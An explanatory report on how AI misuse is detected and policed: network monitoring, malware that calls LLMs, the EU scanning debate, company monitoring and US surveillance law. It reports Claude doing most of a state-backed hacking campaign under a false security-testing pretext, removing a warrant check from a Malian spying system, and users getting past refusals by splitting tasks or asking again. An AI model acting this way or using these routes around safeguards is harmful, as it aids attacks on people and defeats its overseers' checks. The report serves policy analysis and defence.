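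An employer also has two advantages over a state looking for AI misuse. It owns the computers, so it can combine the traffic's destination with evidence from the device, and the behaviour it wants to find is common. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44 percent of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. With a base rate that high, even a mediocre detector would be right much of the time, and the employer would not have to judge anyone's intentions.

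### Malware that calls a chatbot

The destination can also expose malware that sends requests to an AI model while it runs, such as PromptSteal, which the Russian hacking group APT28 has used. According to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*, PromptSteal prompts a Chinese open-weight model on the hosting site Hugging Face to write Windows commands, then runs them to collect and steal data. Google Cloud also lists PromptFlux, which prompts Google's Gemini to rewrite the malware's code. Google classes it as experimental.

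A newer example, ClosedQuorum, can consult four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) and follow the majority. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it can continue if one of the services is unavailable. According to the technology adviser Mark Neely's *When command and control moves into model APIs* (2026), the security company Cisco Talos analysed the program but has not confirmed that anyone has used it in an attack.

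*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) argues that several kinds of AI-powered malware must send stolen documents to an external model for analysis. If a hospital's database server has never contacted an AI company and suddenly starts uploading files to one, its administrators have good reason to investigate, though the same connection from a programmer's laptop would be unremarkable.

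The account behind the requests may not point to the attacker either. *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims' OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* (Mascellino, 2026) describes malware that can fall back on its victims' OpenAI accounts. Traffic that appears to go to an AI service can also be malware disguising its communication with its operators, as Gilvarg (2025) found in *What We Do In The Shadow (AI)*.

Researchers have often found AI-calling malware by examining files rather than traffic. The security company SentinelOne searched a year of suspicious files uploaded to the website VirusTotal. It looked for prompts and for the access keys that AI companies issue to customers. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports finding more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys, and discovering MalTerminal, possibly the earliest AI-calling malware. Most of the 7,000 files were harmless programs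 whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A key alone was therefore weak evidence of malware, and the researchers had to examine the prompts to judge what a program was for.

Prompts are encrypted as they cross the network, so a network observer can't take that second step. Security companies have instead concentrated on the infected device. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes a free tool that Cisco Talos has released for hunting such malware. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) argues that existing tools for spotting suspicious behaviour on a device can stop malicious code written by AI before it runs. These tools don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code.

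### Models that send nothing

None of these methods works on someone who runs an open-weight model at home. The ten models in the September 2026 benchmark are small enough for a good home computer, and anyone running them there would produce none of the traffic the researchers measured. The only trace on the network might be the original download, which looks the same whatever the person plans to do with the model.

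A local model can still leak information through physical signals from the computer. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a classifier that used such signals to identify which of 50 words a model was producing, with 97.2 percent accuracy. The attacker first needs a few hundred recordings of each word and physical access to the hardware, and a real model uses far more than 50 words. Police who can get that close to a suspect's computer could often seize it and read the conversations directly.

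## Scanning messages on the device: the European Union's child abuse proposal

Police can seize the computers of a few suspects, but not everyone's. Client-side scanning would instead make every phone check its owner's messages or pictures before encrypting them. The European Union has debated since 2022 whether to require this to find images of child sexual abuse, a plan critics call "Chat Control". Abuse images are a useful test of scanning because technology companies already search unencrypted services for them and publish some error rates.

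### Four years of negotiation

In December 2020 a change in EU law brought messaging apps and webmail under strict rules on the confidentiality of communications. Some companies were already scanning for child abuse images, so the EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 that let them continue. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) lists five companies that reported using the exemption: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers.

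The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed permanent rules in May 2022. They would have required providers to detect and report abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sex (Council of the EU, 2025). Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the draft also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, through client-side scanning.

The European Parliament rejected that in November 2023. It wanted detection orders to be a last resort, each approved by a judicial authority. The member states' governments, who negotiate through the Council, took until November 2025 to agree on a position, which dropped the duty to scan but kept voluntary scanning. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who feared that regulators would press companies to scan voluntarily.

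By then neither Parliament nor the Council wanted to force companies to scan encrypted messages. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports that they still disagreed because the Council wanted to let companies scan all their users, while Parliament wanted to make them scan suspects.

The temporary exemption expired on 3 April 2026, during these talks, after Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would keep scanning anyway. In July the EU adopted a new exemption, which lasts until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary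 derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes any communication "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied", so it does not cover WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

The permanent rules were still unsettled in early December 2026. Parliament insists on limiting searches to particular users, with a judge's approval, and to known images. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning of all users permanent. At least nine governments want that scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community.

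In June, negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. Ireland, which chairs the Council, has since proposed deleting the explicit protection for these messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). The German Bar Association warns that this could lead to client-side scanning. The next talks are due on 8 December. EU law does not currently require any company to scan private messages, and the exemption does not cover encrypted ones.

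### Matching a picture to a list

To find known images, a scanner computes a hash of each picture, which is a short string of numbers, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already verified. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses a picture.

A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It then compares each square with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the neighbour is brighter and 0 otherwise. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows make a 64-bit hash. The scanner counts the bits that differ between two hashes and reports a match if the count is no more than a threshold *t*.

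If unrelated pictures produced random bits, the chance that two of them matched would be

(C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)) / 2^64

where C(64, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 64 bits. With a threshold of 10, this is about one in 100 million. But the scanner compares each picture with the whole list. If the list holds a million hashes, about one innocent picture in 100 will match something on it. Lowering the threshold to 4 cuts this to about one in 27 million, but the scanner then misses more of the altered copies. Commercial systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use longer hashes, which allow more tolerance for the same risk of error. Real pictures are also not random, since many photographs have a bright sky above dark ground.

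### Judging a new picture or a conversation

A hash list can't identify a picture that nobody has verified, so companies check new images with a classifier, a model that is trained on labelled examples and gives each picture a score. Other classifiers look for grooming in text and account data. Under the July regulation, these grooming classifiers may rely only on relevant indicators and risk factors, such as a large age difference and the likely presence of a child.

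The regulation also requires a person to confirm new images and suspected grooming before the company reports them. It does not require this for matches with known images, where someone has already looked at the original.

### What the companies measured

The companies measured their own error rates, and each did it differently. The European Commission collected these figures:

| Company | Error rate, 2023 | Error rate, 2024 | What it counts |
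|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Content that Meta removed and later restored |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases of new material or grooming in which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | none | none | Microsoft said it had too little data |

All these rates are shares of flagged items, so they measure precision, not how often the software flags an innocent picture. Meta's figure is probably too low because it includes only mistakes that users appealed successfully. Some innocent people won't appeal, especially over an accusation like this.

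In 2021 Apple planned to check pictures on iPhones before they went to its online storage, using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. It reported 3 false matches in a test on 100 million innocent pictures. The European figures suggest a similar false-positive rate. Microsoft identified about 2.7 abuse images per million items it processed worldwide in 2024. If 0.54 percent of those matches were wrong, as at Google, the false-positive rate would be about 1.5 in 100 million. This estimate combines two companies' data, but it suggests that Apple's result was realistic.

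Measurements of classifiers are harder to interpret. The Commission's impact assessment for the 2022 proposal cites a report by Thorn, an American charity that makes detection software, that its classifier could find 80 percent of the abuse images in a test set with 99.9 percent precision. But precision depends on the share of images in the test set that showed abuse, and that share is tiny in private messages.

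### A billion pictures a day

The table assumes that people in the EU send a billion pictures a day, a little over two each. It also assumes that 2.7 per million are known abuse images, as in Microsoft's data, and that new abuse images are equally common. The false-positive rate for hash matching is Apple's. The rate for the classifier is inferred from Thorn's result under two guesses about the test set.

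| Method | Abuse images found per day | Innocent pictures flagged per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 2,700 | 30 | 99% |
| Classifier, if 1% of the test set was abuse | 2,160 | about 8,100 | 21% |
| Classifier, if half of the test set was abuse | 2,160 | about 800,000 | 0.27% |

Hash matching works well even at this scale. Apple also intended to review an account only after about 30 matches, so a single false match would have had no consequences.

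The classifier could be useful or hopeless, depending on a detail of the test that the headline figure leaves out. In the worst case, reviewers would have to look at 800,000 innocent pictures a day. At a minute each, that would take nearly 1,700 people working eight-hour days. Many would be pictures that their owners least want strangers to see, such as photographs of children in the bath or of nude young adults.

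Yubo's classifiers do far better than this worst case, with 87 percent of flagged cases leading to action in 2024. Grooming is probably much more common on an app full of teenagers than in European messages as a whole, which makes the flags more reliable. This is a reason to run classifiers only on the services with the most abuse.

### What the police could use

Most reports reach European police through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation to which US companies must report abuse images they find. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 99,375 of them, or 48 percent, not criminally relevant under German law.

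Not all of these were scanning errors. A correct match can show something that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany, and a report can also concern text or a picture of someone whose age is unclear. So a company's error rate can be 0.5 percent even if nearly half of all reports are useless to prosecutors. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, who campaigns against the scanning, puts the true error rate at 50 to 75 percent, citing the German police and a former EU commissioner, but this counts every legally irrelevant report as a software error.

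Other countries' figures also show a large gap between reports and investigations. Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. In 2022 they opened more cases from fewer reports. Sweden told the Commission that several reports can concern the same person. One case may therefore cover many reports.

The benefit of scanning is harder to measure. Austria received about 18,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and identified six children from them. Finland identified 1,045 children in cases of online abuse that year, but its figures do not show how many of those cases began with a scan. The Commission could not link convictions to companies' reports either, and concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the scanning was proportionate.

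Scanning catches people who take little care to avoid it. Meta has never hidden that it scans, yet it found 1.5 million abuse images and videos connected with EU users in 2024, down from 3.6 million the year before. NCMEC's reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from 831,700 to 344,200 over the same period, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose slightly. NCMEC attributes part of the fall to services that adopted end-to-end encryption. Meta began to encrypt Messenger by default in December 2023, which made offenders there harder to detect even if they took no precautions themselves. NCMEC also began to let companies combine reports about one widely shared item, so the number of reports fell by more than the amount of abuse they described.

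### Abuse images made with AI

A new AI-generated abuse image is not on any hash list. Scanners can recognise copies once an analyst has found and verified it, but a person with an image generator can make another in seconds, faster than an analyst can verify it. Scanners would therefore have to rely more on classifiers, which have much higher error rates.

If someone makes child abuse images at home with an open-weight model, message scanning can detect the images only if that person shares them. Scanning every picture saved on a device could detect them earlier, but that would be a search of people's private files, well beyond the messages and uploads that the 2022 proposal covered.

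The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts look for abuse images online, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It classed 65 percent of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. These totals count videos that analysts found and confirmed, so they don't measure how many people made them or how many remain in private hands. But better searching alone could hardly explain such a large rise, and video generators improved greatly that year.

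NCMEC's numbers are larger but much less informative. NCMEC received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data it was collecting to train AI models. Amazon mostly matched that data against lists of known images, so these reports mainly concern older pictures that had ended up in a training set, not pictures made by AI. Amazon also said it had set a deliberately loose threshold, which produced many false positives, and NCMEC said the reports lacked the details police would need to act on them.

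Investigators may also waste time searching for a child who exists only in an AI image. Other AI images show real children, using faces taken from ordinary photographs. A separate EU directive, agreed in June 2026, criminalises what the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) calls "new technological offences", but it does not help anyone find the offenders.

### Who controls the list

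In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers made the main objection to client-side scanning, arguing that it amounts to bulk interception on everybody's own devices. Unlike a wiretap, which needs a target, a scanner searches everyone, including people nobody suspects.

They worry more about how the scanner could be used once it is installed. The software compares pictures with a list and works the same way whatever the list contains. A government could add a banned cartoon or a photograph of a protest, and users could not tell, because the list contains only hashes. A hacker who took control of the scanner could also misuse it. The July regulation itself acknowledges that criminals could exploit any weakening of encryption.

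Abelson and colleagues also pointed out that offenders can study software that runs on their own phones. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had extracted NeuralHash from the iPhone's operating system and produced two unrelated pictures with the same hash. Someone could use such a picture to incriminate an innocent person. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such pairs. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

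Child-protection groups and police reply that the alternative is to leave abuse undetected. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* reports the IWF's view that matching known images is effective, protects privacy and is already in use. When the exemption was about to lapse in March 2026, Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, said she was gravely concerned about the loss of evidence, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Europol had processed 1.1 million of NCMEC's reports in the previous year. The Children's Rights Alliance also wants lasting protection, according to *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* (Murphy, 2026).

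Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, answered the security argument more directly in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be made safe in many situations, and wanted critics to assess particular designs. Apple's design, for example, would have used only hashes supplied by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries, so no single government could have secretly added a picture.

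That would protect against secret additions, but much less against a law that openly orders Apple to search for something else, since Apple could no longer say that it had no way to do so. Hash matching is accurate, as the IWF says, but that does not help if a government puts the wrong pictures on the list.

### From images to requests for AI help

A government that had installed scanners for abuse images might want to use them to detect AI misuse as well, but it would first have to decide what the scanners should compare. Possessing a known abuse image is a crime in almost any circumstances, so a correct match provides most of the evidence a prosecutor needs. There is no list of criminal chatbot requests like the lists of known abuse images. A scanner could recognise a prompt that criminals copy from one another word for word, but most people write their own.

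A more flexible scanner could compare meanings by using a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The scanner would flag a user's request if its embedding was close enough to that of a forbidden request. But a nurse and a poisoner can ask about a fatal dose in the same words, and even a better embedding would not distinguish between their requests.

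The July regulation would not allow such a scanner to read private messages. It permits scanning only for child sexual abuse. The software may look for suspicious patterns in text but must not be able to work out what the text is about, and a scanner for AI requests would have to do that.

Scanning on the device would also add little for ordinary chatbots, whose operators can already read the requests. It would matter only for a service that hid requests from its own operator, or for a model running on the user's computer. To reach those models, the state would have to get the scanner onto every computer able to run one, including those whose owners choose and modify their own operating systems.

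The closest equivalent to an abuse image is the model itself. An open-weight model is a file, so if a state banned one, a scanner could compare the hashes of files on a computer with those of banned models. This would detect exact copies with practically no false alarms. Further training changes the numbers in the file, however, so to detect modified copies the state would need something like a perceptual hash for models, and would have to decide how closely a lawful model may resemble a banned one.

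## Monitoring by the AI company

A chatbot company can already read its customers' requests, so it does not need scanners on their phones. The large companies search these requests for misuse, and since 2024 they have published some of the cases they found.

### From an alarm to a ban

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company first checks for misuse with software, using classifiers, language models that reason about a conversation, hash matching and blocklists. When these flag an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the exchange in context and looks at the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass a serious case to investigators. Banned users can appeal.

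Anthropic follows a similar sequence. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse after finding them through a mix of automated safeguards and human investigation. Some of its classifiers also block an answer before any person has looked at the request. If one of these classifiers raises a false alarm about a toxicologist, the toxicologist is denied one answer, which is far less harmful than a visit from the police. A company can therefore tolerate more errors from a filter that only blocks.

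After finding a suspicious account, investigators look for others run by the same people, using signs such as shared internet infrastructure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small Russian team that used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, with nothing for a classifier to flag. Links between accounts provide the kind of separate evidence needed for a second stage of screening.

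One account can also hide many people. Anthropic traced another account to a reseller that, within days, had passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

### The hacking campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful succeeded.

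The hackers chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

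Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The group also gave Anthropic more evidence than a hacker who asks a chatbot for occasional advice, because it left so much of the work to Claude that almost every step of the operation went through Anthropic's servers.

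Anthropic does not say when the campaign began. Some operations lasted several days, and the hackers broke into some of their targets before anyone stopped them. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, so the group may have kept using the rest for part of that time.

A network observer would have had little chance of recognising the campaign. The hackers' internet provider could have seen heavy encrypted traffic to Anthropic, or to a VPN, and traffic analysis might have suggested that AI agents were producing it. But programmers run such agents all day, and a real security firm testing a client's network would produce much the same traffic. The targets' security staff could have noticed the scans and suspicious logins, but these came from the hackers' machines and would not have shown that Claude was directing them.

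Outsiders sometimes discover an attack without seeing that the attackers used AI. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic's September report links the same method to a Russian espionage group that was using Claude.

### Governments that used Claude to spy

The September 2026 report also covers surveillance operations that Anthropic disrupted between January and July of that year. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks for the state intelligence service. The system collects call records and text messages, recognises people by their voices and flags users of encryption and VPNs. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part of the system that writes a dossier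 on any phone number.

In China, people linked to local police and state security used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and to name ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. Two Iranian units with 16 accounts in total built tools to identify social media users. A commercial vendor was building a system to sort Iranians and people in the Persian Gulf by location and political leaning.

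Anthropic rarely explains what first drew its attention to these operations, and most of its descriptions of the surveillance cases begin with the ban. One Chinese user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the state, which helped to show who was behind the account, but Anthropic does not say that this triggered the investigation.

The report also leaves unclear how long most of the operations lasted. Anthropic caught the commercial vendor at the pilot stage, when it had found no use against real targets. The Chinese operations were further along, since one bureau had already turned its daily routine into a manual for colleagues. In a separate case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen access key for about three weeks. An AI company can therefore take weeks to stop misuse even when it can read the content.

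A foreign agency tapping a cable would have learned almost nothing about the surveillance projects. The Malian consultant's traffic would have looked like that of any programmer using Claude. Users in China generally reach Claude through VPNs or other intermediaries. Local network operators could have seen a little more, but they work under the authority of the governments doing the spying.

Claude's refusals stopped only part of this work. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller pieces. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused to produce a report and then complied when the user asked again. Claude refused when the two Iranian units asked for profiles of people, but helped with much of the software for making them. A request to debug a browser extension looks innocent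 if the filter has no information about what the extension is for.

The bans had mixed results. Mali's system runs on the government's own computers with other AI models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the consultant's account. Losing Claude's help with programming may slow the consultant's later work on the system, but 25 million SIM cards remained under surveillance. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some banned or frustrated users had moved to open-source models, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence.

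### Tips from outside, and cases nobody finds

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that were misusing its AI between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). They included scammers, hackers and propagandists working for governments. Some were careless. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a propaganda operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that revealed the precautions they took to avoid discovery.

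Other investigations begin with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI also gave Anthropic the tip that exposed a Kenyan user producing fake political posts. These tips matter because misusers seldom stay on one platform, and some use several AI models, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. WhatsApp can see scammers approaching victims and the AI company can see them drafting the messages, but either activity may look harmless on its own.

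All these reports cover only the misuse that a company has detected and chosen to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. If the number doubles in a year, misuse may have grown or the company may have improved its detection.

A company can use tips from outsiders to estimate how much misuse it misses. Suppose outsiders identify 100 accounts that prove to be misusing a chatbot, and the company's own systems had already flagged 30 of them. If those 100 are representative of all misuse, the systems have a recall of about 30 percent. The sample probably isn't representative, because outsiders mostly notice misuse that reaches social media or a victim's inbox. It would not include a person who quietly asks for help with a poison. Even so, the estimate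 would be better evidence of recall than a list of successful investigations.

### When the company tells the police

OpenAI's rule is to notify the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The rule came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people and injured about 25. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected and banned the suspect's account in June 2025.

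The automated system had flagged the account, and a human reviewer had examined it. OpenAI did not inform the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. After the suspect's name became public, the company found a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the first account. OpenAI can now consider a referral even if a user has not discussed the target, method and time of an attack.

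The old threshold looks too high after this case, but the right threshold also depends on how many other people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. If there were thousands of them, a rule that caught this suspect would also have sent the police to all of those people. Geist (2026), who criticised the pressure on OpenAI after the shooting, argued that holding chatbot companies liable for reporting private conversations to the police would also create risks.

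OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) observed in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. At that rate it would make about 800 referrals a year, or roughly one to three per million users if it has several hundred million. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the referrals concerned people who were dangerous.

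OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' conversations and 620 for other account data. Both numbers rose from the previous half-year, when OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 and 224, but OpenAI still sends far more reports than it receives requests.

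### Filters in late 2026

OpenAI has also begun to use milder measures that do not involve the police. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can now end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. ChatGPT will inevitably end some chats by mistake, such as a novelist's chat about a violent scene, but the user can then start a new one.

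Anthropic's filters work best when the subject of a request is itself alarming. Its biology classifiers block dangerous virus research on its stronger models so reliably that one researcher planning bird flu experiments used only two of its weakest models. That greatly reduced how much Claude could help, but the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks.

Ambiguous research is harder to block. In about an hour, another user got Opus 5, a much more capable model, to write a complete grant application on how pox viruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed the application because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

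Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger protections than the models the hackers used. That is encouraging, but anyone skilled enough to get past those protections might also have escaped detection.

According to Anthropic, tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were too weak to help a skilled person with dangerous biology, but it can no longer be sure of this for its current models. It therefore launched recent models, notably Claude Fable 5, with filters that restrict a wide range of biology questions, including many that could help with medicine as well as weapons. Some other companies' models are more permissive, so a researcher can ask them the questions that Claude refuses to answer.

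### Could a law make companies look?

AI companies currently choose how closely to monitor their users. In the United States, a law requiring them to monitor users would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. A company that searches its customers' data for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime can usually give that evidence to the police. If the government requires the search, the company may become the government's agent, in which case the search must meet the same constitutional standard as a police search.

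The law on child abuse images relies on this distinction. Companies must report the images they find but do not have to look for any. *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (de Mello Barreto, 2025), quotes a federal appeals court's statement that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

The police need a warrant to search further than the company did. Appeals courts disagree about whether that means they need one to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has opened. Two have required a warrant, and two have let the police open the file without one. So when a human reviewer at an AI company reads a conversation to check for classifier mistakes, the police also have a stronger case for reading it without a warrant.

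The other important rule is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to dialled numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. Read broadly, the doctrine would cover everything a person types into a chatbot. But courts have become more protective of digital data. A federal appeals court extended protection to emails held by an internet provider in 2010, and the Supreme Court did the same for mobile phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

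The court in *Carpenter* considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered and whether their collection was inescapable and automatic. De Mello Barreto applies these tests to chatbots. Conversations can expose intimate thoughts directly, and very many people have them, so the first two tests favour protection. The third gives less support because users choose to type their questions, though that may change as AI becomes part of ordinary work software.

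De Mello Barreto considers two ways to regulate AI misuse. The first copies the law on child abuse images and requires companies only to report what they find. A company can avoid this duty by not looking, or by designing a service it cannot inspect. The second copies the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to obtain the records. An AI version could require companies to scan for a few catastrophic dangers, such as attempts to build biological weapons, and to delete other records after a fixed time.

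Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines a different duty that would apply to cloud companies that rent out computers for training AI. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring these companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

Lu argues that the government could probably obtain a customer's name, payment details and computing usage, because cloud companies keep these as ordinary business records, but that training data the customer has encrypted should be protected. Lu compares encryption to locking papers in a case, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has objected that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives a text no constitutional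 protection. Others reply that a knowledgeable reader can translate a foreign language but cannot guess an encryption key. The Supreme Court had not settled the question when Lu wrote.

Lu also relies on the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak. A law could probably make a cloud company report how long a training run lasted. Requiring the company to judge whether a model might be used for attacks would be harder to defend, because that judgment is an opinion. Lu argues that making its programmers write decryption software would be compelled speech, because code can be a form of expression. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

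De Mello Barreto and Lu agree that a duty to report known misuse is much safer legally than a duty to search for it, but they differ over how much further a law could go. De Mello Barreto thinks compulsory record-keeping, and perhaps narrow scanning, could survive a court challenge with enough safeguards. Lu's reasoning suggests a serious obstacle, since a company that scans only because the law requires it looks very much like a government agent. A court might still find the scanning reasonable, but the bank precedent would not settle the question, because the 1970 law covered transactions rather than the contents of private conversations.

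De Mello Barreto thinks that choosing to type a question weakens a user's claim to privacy, at least for now, while Lu thinks that choosing to encrypt data strengthens it. Both could be right, in which case the same user would have more protection on an encrypted service than on an ordinary chatbot.

The banking model fits prohibited development better than misuse, because no numerical threshold separates dangerous conversations from harmless ones. For development, a law can set a reporting threshold in FLOP, as it does in dollars for banks, and a cloud company can often tell from its own usage records when a customer has probably crossed it.

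The Fourth Amendment also generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States, so the Chinese hackers and the Malian consultant probably could not have relied on it. But a company does not always know where its users are, and a filter that scans all requests to find foreign spies also scans those of Americans.

### Services that cannot read requests

Some newer chatbots answer requests that their operators cannot read. They use confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot see into.

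The chip first issues a signed statement identifying the software inside the sealed area. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the software with a version the company published. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. The model reads the request and writes its answer inside the sealed area, and the answer leaves encrypted. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip or the published software could expose their requests.

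Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the chip. De Mello Barreto notes that some companies are developing it for AI, but it requires far more computation than ordinary processing.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer confidential computing to their cloud customers, and Lu notes that Google specifically promotes it for AI. Apple introduced a sealed system in 2024 for iPhone requests that are too demanding for the phone. Google and WhatsApp announced similar systems for some of their AI features in 2025, and Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal, has built a chatbot called Confer on the same principle. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, offers less protection because its servers read each request while answering it, although it encrypts saved conversations so that Proton cannot read them later.

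A sealed service can still run a classifier alongside the model and refuse dangerous requests. But if the classifier alerts a reviewer, the company learns something about a conversation it has promised not to see. Such alerts would raise much the same objections as client-side scanning, and users could find the reporting function in the published software. Without alerts, nobody at the company reviews conversations, and it has no text to give the police. It can still see payments, account details and the amount of use.

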